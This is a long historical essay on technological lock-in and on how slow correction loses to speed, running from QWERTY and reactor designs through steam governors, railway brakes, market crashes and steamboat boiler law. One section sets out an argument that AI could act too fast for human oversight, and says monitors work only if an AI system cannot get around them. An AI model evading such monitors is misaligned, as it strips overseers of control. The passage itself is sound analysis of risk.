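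Paul David traced QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which came in during the late 1880s and was taught on QWERTY from the beginning. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the keyboard that offices had. Rival manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, and few employers wanted to pay for it because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Between 1895 and 1905, the main manufacturers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

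David concluded that the typewriter industry had standardised on "the wrong system" when it adopted QWERTY. His evidence came from a rival layout, the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, which August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their shorter article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), criticises a Navy experiment in which 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75 per cent faster, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. The experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, but measured the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the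 early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, the keyboard's inventor, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, and according to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested both keyboards, he ran the experiment himself.

Strong ran his own test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster.

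This criticism undermines nearly all of the Navy's result, but it does much less damage to David's explanation of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that some fast typists used other keyboards. Thomas Osborne, for example, reached 126 words a minute in Toronto in 1888 on the Caligraph, a rival machine. They also argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on their own keyboards. Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered, and that they did not address David's argument about typing schools.

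Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, disputes how Liebowitz and Margolis interpreted the ergonomic studies they cited, which had found Dvorak 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster than QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in these results, but Kay says that an edge of that size should help a product beat its rivals in an ordinary competitive market. If Dvorak is 5 per cent faster and retraining takes 100 hours, a typist recovers the time after roughly 2,000 hours of typing. That is about a year for a full-time typist and much longer for most other people.

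Computer users can now switch their keyboards to Dvorak almost for free, and few have done so. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that Dvorak has little to offer. But the same result would also be expected if the main obstacle had always been retraining, which software does not reduce.

QWERTY probably owes its position partly to its early history. Sholes was not convinced that it was the best layout, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Do Keyboards Have the QWERTY Layout* notes that he applied for a patent on a different one in 1889, a year before he died. But QWERTY is a poor example of a society stuck with a serious mistake, because the loss in typing speed is only a few per cent and may not be real.

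### Light-water reactors

The choice of a nuclear reactor design has much higher stakes. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, but light-water reactors took over instead.

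Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors mainly to the US Navy's early decision to develop them for submarines. By the time a market for civilian power stations existed, light water had a long head start, and it became entrenched before other designs were ready to compete.

The Navy's choice of reactor was a major decision made for good reasons, including a submarine's need for a compact reactor. Those reasons had little to do with what would make a good power station on land, so for electricity companies the head start was close to an accident. The rest of the story fits Arthur's mechanism well, because companies learn to build reactors by building them.

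It is much harder to say what the world lost. Cowan describes light water as a technology that people consider inferior. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and says that it blocked alternatives that were both safer and more economical. Most of those alternatives never got comparable funding or years of operation, so problems such as cost overruns had less chance to appear. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors into the 1980s, with long delays and large cost overruns. This is some evidence against the idea that a clearly better design was available, though one country's programme doesn't settle the question.

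Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam car could weigh about as much as an ordinary car and cost no more in fuel. Historians of the car can't check this comparison on the road, because nobody spent the seventy years before the study improving steam cars.

### Thomas Hughes's technological momentum

In Arthur's model, adopters choose between finished products, but the historian Thomas Hughes studied systems that people were still extending decades after they began. He counted companies, engineers, investors and laws as parts of these systems, along with the machines. Such systems become harder to steer as they grow, which Hughes called technological momentum.

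Electric power in Chicago became harder to change as more people came to depend on it. Early power stations mostly sold lighting, so their expensive generators did little for much of the day. Samuel Insull, who took over a Chicago electricity company in 1892, sought daytime customers such as streetcar lines and factories. The extra sales spread the cost of the generators over more hours, which let Insull cut prices and attract more customers. Those customers then bought motors and appliances that suited his supply. In the early years, a Chicago factory owner could stay with steam, install a private generator or buy power from a utility. A generation later, the city's transport and much of its industry ran on the network, and engineers, lenders and regulators had built careers and rules around it.

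Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Hughes thought that influence always runs in both directions, but that people have a good deal of freedom to shape a young system, and the system shapes them more as it ages and grows. Insull had to go out and find customers for his network, so it did not grow by its own logic.

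A technology can also lose momentum. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American public turned against nuclear power, even though a large industry had been built on it. Understanding Society applies Hughes's term "momentum" to light-water reactors, and attributes their persistence to commercial, institutional and regulatory causes. The two examples seem compatible, since momentum may keep one reactor design ahead of the others without leading to more orders for reactors.

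Hughes's idea is hard to test because nobody can measure momentum in advance, so a historian can use it to explain either a technology's survival or its collapse afterwards. Arthur's model at least gives a number that could turn out to be wrong. Hughes's idea is more useful for identifying the people and organisations that keep an old system going, and what they would want in return for changing it.

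### What it costs to change course

Arthur argued that small subsidies cannot dislodge an entrenched technology, but that a large enough one will swing the whole market to its rival. In his model, the cost of switching the market grows faster than the leader's advantage. Suppose A is 30 adopters ahead of B, with the same gap of 2 and bonus of 0.1 as before. A government that wants B to win must pay each newcomer enough to choose it, at first about 5. The payment shrinks as B catches up and can stop once B leads by 20, for a total of about 125. If the government waits until A is 800 ahead, the first payment is 82 and the total is about 34,000. The lead is then about 27 times as large, but the cost is about 270 times as large. Change never becomes impossible, but its cost could easily exceed what a government would pay.

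People cannot switch away from some technologies one by one. Arthur gave the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once many more drivers use one side than the other, everyone else joins them. Paying a few drivers to switch sides after that would cause collisions without changing which side the others use.

Sweden had to move everyone at once when it switched from driving on the left to the right. Its neighbours already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic. Voters still rejected the change by a large majority in a 1955 referendum. Parliament approved it in 1963, and over the next four years workers moved signs and rebuilt junctions, bus companies got vehicles with doors on the other side, and officials ran a long publicity campaign. Early on Sunday 3 September 1967,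 drivers crossed to the right side of the road. Accidents fell for a while, probably because people were driving more carefully, and later went back to about their usual level.

Sweden had some advantages that other societies may lack. Its government had authority over all the roads and could set one date for everyone to switch. Drivers kept their cars and most of their skills, and no large industry depended on keeping traffic on the left. By contrast, a railway that changes its gauge has to persuade neighbouring railways to change too or give up through trains. An electricity company cannot quickly convert a light-water reactor into a gas-cooled one. It can choose a different design for its next power station, but only if people still know how to build it.

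## When speed outruns correction

A country may need decades to replace its power stations, but a correction to a moving machine can be too late by only a few seconds, even when nobody opposes it. Engineers first worked out why by studying steam engines, which had to run at a steady speed under a changing load.

### Watt's governor

An engine driving a cotton mill speeds up when workers disconnect some of the looms and slows down when they connect them again. A worker could keep the speed steady by constantly adjusting the steam valve by hand. In the late 1780s, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton automated this work with the centrifugal governor, after Boulton saw a spinning pendulum control the pressure between the millstones at the Albion Mill in London. They tried to keep their governor secret, but others were copying it by 1793, according to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*.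 *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 75,000 steam engines in England had one in 1868.

*The Watt Governor* (Leine, 2004) describes how the governor works. The engine turns a spindle from which two heavy balls hang on arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and the arms partly close the steam valve, so the engine gets less steam and slows down. If it slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens again. Engineers call this feedback control because the engine's speed adjusts the valve, which in turn changes the speed.

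Watt's governor reduces a change in speed without removing it. After workers disconnect some looms, the engine must keep running slightly fast, because only a higher speed holds the balls further out and keeps the valve partly closed. The remaining error in speed is (P − R)/F, where P is the driving power, R is the resistance of the load, and F is the strength of the governor's response. With 20 units of spare power, the engine runs 5 units too fast under a governor of strength 4, but only 1 unit too fast under a governor of strength 20. A mill owner who wanted even thread therefore had good reason to want a stronger governor.

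A governor that is too strong causes a different problem, which engineers called hunting. The balls and the engine both take time to respond, so the valve may still be closing when the engine has already slowed enough. The engine then runs too slowly, the valve opens too far, and the speed swings up again.

### Maxwell and Vyshnegradsky on hunting

In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell pointed out that a disturbance to a governed machine can grow steadily, die away steadily, swing back and forth more and more widely, or swing less and less. A good governor allows only disturbances that die away, whether steadily or in shrinking swings. Maxwell showed that the outcome depends on the roots of an equation, so an engineer could in principle check a design for stability before building it.

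One of his examples was a governor that Fleeming Jenkin had designed for electrical experiments, with adjustments that made it stronger or weaker. As the experimenters turned up its strength, it corrected the speed more and more quickly, until the governor began "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. In Maxwell's notation, this governor is stable only if

(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

M is the inertia of the machine and B is the inertia of the governor's moving part. F is how strongly excess speed pushes that part, G is how strongly its movement brakes the machine, and Y is the friction that resists its movement. When M, B and F are all 1, the condition for stability becomes Y(1 + Y) > G. Halving the friction from 1 to 0.5 therefore lowers the limit on braking strength from 2 to 0.75. Maxwell's remedy was to add friction by hanging a weight in a thick liquid. He noticed that inventors tended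 to overlook these oscillations because they were thinking about the machine and "the way in which it is designed to act".

Maxwell was mostly concerned with governors for scientific instruments. Ivan Vyshnegradsky, an engineering professor in St Petersburg who later became Russia's finance minister, analysed the ordinary steam engine with a Watt governor in 1876. Sotomayor, Mello and Braga, in *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System*, give a general form of his condition:

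b × I × η / m > 1

Here b is the damping friction in the governor, I is the inertia of the flywheel, m is the mass of each ball, and η is how much the engine's speed changes with its load. An engine with a score of 1.2 runs steadily. If its maker improves the bearings and cuts the friction by a quarter, the score falls to 0.9 and the engine hunts. Åström's *Governors and Stability Theory* lists heavier balls, less friction, a lighter flywheel and a more uniform speed as changes that make the engine less stable. A buyer might well have seen some of these changes as improvements.

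### Did better engines really hunt more?

Historians often say that improvements in design made governed engines less reliable towards the middle of the nineteenth century, and Sotomayor and colleagues repeat the claim. The usual explanation is that better machining removed friction that had been steadying the governors without anyone realising it.

Vyshnegradsky's condition shows that this could have happened, but showing that it did would require measurements of friction in older and newer engines. Friction is only one of four quantities in the condition, and Sotomayor and colleagues do not single it out as the cause. The timing is also doubtful, because Bissell lists hunting among the problems that became apparent as governors spread in the early nineteenth century.

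Bissell names friction as a cause of hunting, but this need not contradict Vyshnegradsky's rule, because there are two kinds of friction. Viscous friction, like the drag of thick oil, grows with speed and steadies a swinging part. Dry friction can hold a part still until the force on it is large enough to move it, which delays the response. Vyshnegradsky left dry friction out of his calculation. In 1885 the French engineer Henry Léauté showed that governors with dry friction could go on oscillating.

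A governor with dry friction can also recover from small disturbances but not large ones. Furtat and Kuznetsov (2025) model such a governor in *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations* and find that it settles after any disturbance if its stiffness multiplied by its viscous damping is more than 1. At a product of 0.75, it still settles after a small disturbance, but a large one can leave it oscillating indefinitely. An engine with that governor could run well for months, then start oscillating when somebody disconnected half the mill's machinery at once.

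So the historians' claim is plausible for viscous friction, but it is unproven as an account of what happened and misleading about friction in general. Whatever the cause, few engine builders could have looked up the answer, because ordinary engineers remained unaware of Maxwell's theory for many years, according to the historian Stuart Bennett, whom Åström quotes.

### Strength multiplied by delay

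A simpler model puts all the lateness into one number. Let x be the error, such as the number of revolutions per minute (rpm) by which an engine is too fast. The controller changes x at a rate of k times the error it measured T seconds ago:

x′(t) = −k × x(t − T)

The error dies away only if kT is below π/2, or about 1.57. To see why, suppose the error swings back and forth at a constant size, as x = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives ω sin(ωt) = k cos(ωt − ωT), which holds if ωT is π/2 (a quarter of a full swing) and k equals ω, so kT = π/2. The swings die away if the correction is weaker or comes sooner, and grow if it is stronger or comes later.

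Suppose an engine is running 10 rpm too fast when the controller starts, and k is 0.5 per second, so a measured error of 10 rpm slows the engine by 5 rpm every second. The engine settles if the delay T is 1 second (kT = 0.5), but not if it is 4 seconds (kT = 2).

| Seconds | Error with a 1-second delay (rpm) | Error with a 4-second delay (rpm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −10 |
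| 6 | −0.1 | −15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 14 | 0 | 20 |

In the slow case the engine reaches the right speed after two seconds, but the controller is still working from the first reading and keeps slowing it down. By the time the readings show a speed below the target, the engine is 15 rpm too slow. The same correction works well with a short delay, but here it doubles the original error within 14 seconds.

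The model is only an analogy for governments. A legislature has no fixed k or T, and its members can look ahead, while the controller in the model only reacts to old readings. A slow government may also do too little rather than too much. Governments took about fifty years to act on leaded petrol, for example, and they did not then overshoot. Still, it seems that governments can make things worse by responding forcefully to old information, and that acting more gently may help if nobody can shorten the delay.

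### Trains on a single track

The operator of an engine whose speed keeps swinging above and below the right level has several chances to correct the problem, but a train driver who brakes too late has no second chance.

Brakes have to remove a train's energy of motion, which grows with the square of its speed. If the driver takes t seconds to react and the brakes slow the train at a constant rate a, the stopping distance from speed v is

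d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose a train driver takes 5 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the train by half a metre per second every second. At 30 miles an hour, the train travels 67 metres before the brakes act and 180 metres afterwards, or about 250 metres in all. At 60 miles an hour, the two distances are 134 and 720 metres, or about 850 metres in all. Doubling the speed doubles the reaction distance and quadruples the braking distance. If two such trains approach each other at the same speed, the drivers need to see each other from twice the stopping distance away.

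Early American railways were mostly single-track and ran trains at up to 30 miles an hour. *The Control Revolution* (Beniger, 1986) describes how they tried to keep trains apart. On long, quiet lines, all the trains ran one way one day and the other way the next. On busier lines, the first train to reach a halfway siding waited there for the other. These methods worked badly without standard signals, standard timetables or synchronised watches. A driver who came round a bend and saw another train might not have had enough track left to stop, even with good brakes.

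On 5 October 1841 two Western Railroad passenger trains collided head-on, killing a conductor and a passenger and injuring 17 other people. The company, which was then building its line from Worcester, Massachusetts, towards Albany, responded by splitting the line into divisions with their own managers and setting out who answered to whom. According to Beniger, it put each train under its conductor, who carried a synchronised watch, followed a precise timetable, and had detailed instructions for delays and breakdowns.

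Beniger calls these conductors "programmed" and suggests they may have been the first people used as programmable decision-makers in a fast-moving system. The comparison is a little strained, but it explains why the reform could work without faster communication. A conductor whose train was late could not ask headquarters what to do, but he no longer needed to, because the managers had decided in advance. The conductor coming the other way had the same instructions, so each could predict what the other would do.

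Beniger saw the railways as the first sign of a wider "crisis of control". Steam moved goods through factories and across the country faster than people could keep track of them by letter and personal contact. By the 1850s, he writes, the railways' main control problem had shifted from collisions to tracking trains, cars and staff. Companies and governments regained control with bureaucracy, the telegraph, punched cards and other ways of handling information, though control became more centralised.

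Beniger may date the end of the train collision problem too early. In July 1856, near Philadelphia, a late excursion train full of children ran head-on into a regular train on a single track, and about 60 people died. He also claims that a society's ability to maintain control is "directly proportional" to the development of its information technologies. That is too simple, because he describes a spiral in which better control makes higher speeds possible. If a company uses each improvement in signalling to run faster trains, its drivers may have no more time to react than they had before.

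### The Armagh disaster

On 12 June 1889 a train taking Sunday-school children and their families on an outing from Armagh, in the north of Ireland, stalled on a steep hill. The crew decided to take the front carriages on to the next station and come back for the rest. The train's continuous brake worked on every carriage, but only while they were attached to the engine. Once the crew uncoupled the rear carriages, they had only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels to hold them.

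As the engine started, the front part of the train rolled back slightly and pushed the rear part over the stones. The rear carriages ran away down the hill and hit the next train. Staff at Armagh had sent that train after waiting a fixed time, and had no way to tell whether the line was clear. About 80 people died, many of them children.

Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act less than three months later. Inspectors had been recommending its main measures for years, and many railway managers had resisted them. The Act allowed the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways, to require three things on passenger lines:

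- Automatic continuous brakes. On a train with the automatic vacuum brake, the engine maintains a vacuum that holds the brakes off. If the train comes apart, air rushes into the pipe and the brakes go on in both halves.
- The block system. Signalmen divide the line into sections and let a train into a section only after the signalman ahead has confirmed by telegraph that it is clear.
- Interlocking, a mechanical link that prevents a signalman from giving a train a clear signal when the track switches are set against it.

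The automatic brake would almost certainly have saved the children at Armagh. It engages when a carriage breaks loose, without anyone having to notice, which cuts the reaction time to almost nothing. The block system keeps enough empty track ahead of a train for the driver to stop, without changing the driver's reaction time. It also requires staff to hold a train until they hear that the track ahead is clear, whereas under the old rule they sent the next train unless they had heard of a problem.

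These measures still depended on people. The line at Quintinshill in Scotland used the block system, but in 1915 a signalman there forgot about a train standing outside his signal box and accepted a troop train onto the same track. More than 200 people died in Britain's worst railway disaster.

### Wiener's two time scales

In his 1960 article on automation, Norbert Wiener worried about machines that learn, because their makers might not know what the machines would do. He accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task. He wrote that "man and machine operate on two distinct time scales", and that similar trouble arises whenever a fast controller and a slow one have to work together, whether the human is the faster or the slower.

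If a machine finishes before anyone understands what it is doing, people can control it only by choosing its purpose before it starts. The weak step in this argument is assuming that nothing can intervene in time because no person can. Watt's governor reacts faster than a man at a valve, without understanding anything. Wiener knew this, and had named cybernetics, his science of control, partly in honour of Maxwell's paper on governors. He could reply that an automatic safeguard also needs the right purpose. A governor that is too strong makes an engine less steady, and someone has to find that out before connecting it.

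### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets offer a good test of Wiener's argument, because computers trade in thousandths of a second and leave a detailed record. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling when an investment company started to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of large American companies. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling.

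High trading volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon some of it came from fast trading firms passing the same contracts back and forth. The two US market regulators later found that in 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their own holdings. The selling program treated this volume as a sign of a busy market and sold faster, which created more trading and led to still more sales. This loop amplified changes in speed, whereas a governor opposes them.

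At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds because the next trades would have pushed the price outside a set range. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers came in. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

Five seconds gives a fund manager hardly any time to react, but it is long enough for trading programs and some alert traders to place buy orders. The pause therefore supports Wiener's view that people were too slow to intervene, but it also suggests that something else could. This is only one event, though, and the fall might have ended at about that moment anyway. The causes are also disputed. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

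The pause also covered only one market. Trading in individual shares continued on many exchanges, and some buyers had withdrawn. Over the next 15 minutes, shares in some well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. Trading had become tightly coupled, with so little slack between steps that trouble in one market spread to others within seconds. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced pauses for individual shares.

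Automatic pauses can worsen the instability they are meant to control, as a governor that is too strong does. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall, and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the rule could lock them in. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

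### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012 it started using new software that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician had copied the software to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a signal that switched the old program on.

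The old program was supposed to break a large order into small ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough. But Knight had moved the code that kept count in 2005, so the program went on sending orders without registering that the exchanges had already filled earlier ones. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. It lost more than $460 million and within days needed a rescue by other investors.

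The speed of the trading made the loss possible, but Knight's staff had time to act. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error that included the old program's name. Nobody had set these up as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading started, staff could see that something was badly wrong but not what. They guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which switched on the old program there too.

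Knight's staff had misdiagnosed the fault, and their forceful correction made the error grow. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* describes a permanent gap between what people can specify about a program in advance and what it does when it runs. Knight's staff faced that gap while the market was open. They did not need to understand the fault to limit the loss. An automatic cutoff on orders once the firm's total holdings reached a set limit would have stopped the program in the first few minutes, and so would a manager with the authority and the nerve to disconnect everything.

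### Could AI outrun every brake?

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) extends the stopping-distance problem to human survival ("x-risk" means existential risk). AI may cause very rapid change, and people need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If events move fast enough, people will have almost no influence over them, and a future that people do not steer is likely to be bad for them.

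Speed could mean several things in this argument. AI systems may act much faster than the people they replace, as trading programs do. Developers may release new AI systems faster than earlier inventors released comparable technologies. AI may produce other inventions, such as weapons, at a similar pace, and society may change faster as a result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, is concerned about the gap between the first serious warnings and the arrival of highly capable systems. If that gap is short, researchers and governments will have little time to act on the warnings.

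One counterargument listed by AI Impacts is that AI will probably also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. Another is doubt about whether deliberate steering has ever had much to do with the survival of civilisations. AI Impacts also notes that the original argument seems to apply to a wide range of technologies, so it may not help much in identifying the dangerous ones. The history of machines best supports the first counterargument, since the vacuum brake and the five-second pause both acted faster than any person could have.

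Both brakes also responded to something their designers could define beforehand, such as air in a pipe or a price outside a range. The same approach could work for an AI system that acts too fast for its operators, if they can define dangerous behaviour and the system cannot get around the monitor. It is much harder to see what would trigger an automatic brake on a whole society, or who would have the authority to install one. AI might help a government notice a problem sooner and draft a law in an afternoon, but legislators would still have to agree to pass it.

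## Steamboat boilers: a test of speed against safety

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, and Congress passed no law with much effect until 1852. Historians have reconstructed the accident record for many of the years in between, so they can check whether steamboats were getting more dangerous and whether the law helped.

### Low pressure and high pressure

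James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). They got much of their power by condensing the steam, which left a partial vacuum on one side of the piston. A high-pressure engine needs no condenser because the steam pushes the piston directly and then escapes. The force on a piston is the pressure times the piston's area, so a small, light cylinder at 100 psi can do the work of a big low-pressure one.

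High pressure also puts more strain on the boiler. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

pD / 2t

where p is the pressure, D is the diameter and t is the thickness of the plate. A typical Mississippi steamboat boiler was 42 inches across and had quarter-inch iron plates. At 10 psi the stress in the iron was 840 psi, and at 150 psi it was 12,600. Sound, cold wrought iron can bear several times that, but rivet holes, rust and overheating all reduce the margin.

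Watt thought the risk of explosion made high-pressure steam unacceptable. While he and his partner Boulton held their patent, other builders needed their permission to use the best engine available, so his opinion counted for a lot. The patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon introduced high-pressure engines. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, tells this story in an article reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Boulton and Watt could still refuse to build such engines, but many less skilled engineers were willing to, so Watt had lost maker control and could only campaign against them.

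Watt opposed high-pressure steam on principle, but he also had a business to protect. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were spreading exaggerated accounts of an explosion. Their campaign and some well-publicised accidents slowed the adoption of high-pressure steam in Britain but did not stop it.

High-pressure engines suited the Ohio, the Mississippi and the other "western rivers". Boats there needed engines that were powerful enough for swift currents and light enough for shallow water, and the region was short of money and skilled mechanics. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, reports that eastern boats ran at 4 to 8 psi, while western boats started at 50 to 125 psi and passed 200 by the mid-1850s. Low pressure did not guarantee safety, however, and up to 1832, explosions of low-pressure boilers, mostly in the East, had injured more people than explosions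 of high-pressure ones.

### Why boats exploded at landings

Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a landing, as the *Moselle*'s did. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces this to how the boilers got their water.

Hot gases from the fire passed through flues, large iron tubes that ran through the water in the boiler. The water kept the flues cool enough to stay strong. On a western steamboat it normally covered them by only about an inch, compared with six or seven inches in a low-pressure boiler and about 14 in a locomotive. The engine's main shaft drove the pump that replaced the water lost as steam, so the pump stopped when the boat stopped.

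Crews kept the fire going at landings because building up steam again took time. Pressure rose if they held the steam in, but letting it out through the safety valve lowered the water level, and the pump could not restore it. The tops of the flues could then be exposed, overheat and fail. An engineer could avoid both dangers by damping the fire, but that delayed departure.

The doctor pump made this choice unnecessary because it had its own small engine and could feed water to the boilers while the boat stood still. It came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

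Many people blamed racing for the explosions. In 1830 a contributor to the *Journal of the Franklin Institute* described a captain who jumped onto the safety valve and swore he would "beat her, or else blow up". Passengers often urged captains to race. Langlois and colleagues call racing a legendary but debatable cause, and engineers had another reason to raise the pressure. A boat that lacked power in a strong current could hit the rocks or another boat, so an engineer might disable a safety valve partly to avoid a collision.

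### The Franklin Institute's experiments

Steamboat engineers knew that explosions tended to follow low water, but they did not know why. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis in February 1830, killing perhaps 60 people, the House of Representatives told the Treasury to investigate. Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already studying explosions. He agreed to pay about $1,500 for its experiments. *Invention & Technology* describes this payment as the first federal money for private research.

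Between 1831 and 1836, a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache tested several popular theories. It used an iron boiler three feet long and a smaller glass one, both fitted with thermometers and gauges.

- One theory held that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The team found that this did not happen.
- Another held that water entering a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into more steam and burst it. The team found that the pressure fell, and that it fell further when they added more water.
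- Western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. In an abandoned quarry, the team raised the pressure in a boiler gradually until it exploded.

A second group, under Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper. Bache's team also tested the alloy plugs that French law required in steamboat boilers, which were meant to melt as a warning if the boiler overheated. Steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which changed its melting point. Bache's solution was to enclose the alloy in a tube, where it would be exposed to the heat but not the pressure.

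These experiments did not depend on the industry's money, unlike most of the research on leaded petrol. They produced useful results within six years, but few steamboat engineers heard about them. Only 500 copies of the report were printed, apart from its publication in the Institute's journal. In 1849 the Patent Office published 10,000 copies of long extracts from it.

In December 1850, a boy at New Orleans offered the engineer of the steamboat *Knoxville* a pamphlet on boiler explosions. The engineer said that he understood his business and had no use for such books, and the boat exploded the same day. The story comes from Thomas Haldeman, the captain of a nearby boat, who was campaigning for a safety device that the pamphlet's author had invented.

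### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress did little with the Institute's findings until the *Moselle* exploded. Ten weeks later, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but gave inspectors no test to apply. The owner paid the inspector $5 per inspection, and inspections were often careless or fraudulent. An officer whose negligence killed someone could get ten years' hard labour, and courts had to presume that negligence caused an explosion unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

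The 1838 Act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. This kept the pressure down, but on a boat with an engine-driven pump it could make low water more likely. A failed 1832 bill was sounder on this point because it would have banned crews from raising steam at a stop without an adequate water supply.

An 1840 U.S. Senate document said that the Act had helped a little but fell far short of protecting the public. It reported 41 steamboat accidents on western waters in 1839.

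The U.S. Congress replaced the inspection system for passenger boats in August 1852. Once a year, inspectors now had to fill each boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. Water hardly expands when a boiler gives way, so a weak boiler could fail this test without killing anyone. The Act set the highest working pressure for a standard new boiler at 110 psi, which meant testing it at 165. It also required a water supply that worked "whether such vessel is in motion or not", and at least four inches of water above the flues. Inspectors licensed engineers and could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. Anyone who deliberately weighed down a safety valve faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.

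The inspectors did not get everything they asked for. According to Bernhardt, they were satisfied after 1852 if they could keep boats at or below 170 psi. The Treasury also pushed for boats to carry the Evans safety guard, which used Bache's enclosed alloy to warn of overheating, and hundreds of boats had one by 1855. The guard apparently worked badly. Engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery. By the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly dropped it.

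### Was self-regulation failing?

In the standard account, published in 1966, the historian John G. Burke argued that the explosions discredited the belief that the "enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur" was enough to protect the public, and that informed people gradually persuaded a reluctant country to regulate. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, likewise says regulation under the two Acts dramatically reduced explosions and deaths.

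Langlois and colleagues tested this account using data on steamboat explosions and deaths on the western rivers. The data came from a 1993 thesis by David Denault, a member of the group, who had corrected newspaper and government counts using directories of steamboats and their losses. The group divided the number of explosions and deaths by estimates of person-miles, the total distance travelled by passengers and crew. The table shows some of the resulting rates. Multiplying them by the mileage gives the numbers of explosions and deaths.

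| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 30 | 0.080 | 0.60 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 282 | 0.024 | 0.47 |
| 1851 | 1,792 | 10 | 150 | 0.0056 | 0.084 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 238 | 0.0079 | 0.12 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 10 | 0.0022 | 0.0044 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 111 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |

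These figures explain how steamboat travel could become safer while the news got worse. Between 1825 and 1852, the explosion rate fell to about a tenth, but people travelled 40 times as far, so there were four times as many explosions. Boats had also become larger and more crowded, and the average explosion killed twice as many people. Total deaths therefore rose about eightfold, and newspaper readers in 1852 saw those deaths but had no way to look up the rate.

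To separate the effect of the law from other changes, the economists fitted this equation to the years 1825 to 1860:

log(rate) = a + b × year + c × log(age) + d × log(load) + e × (after 1852)

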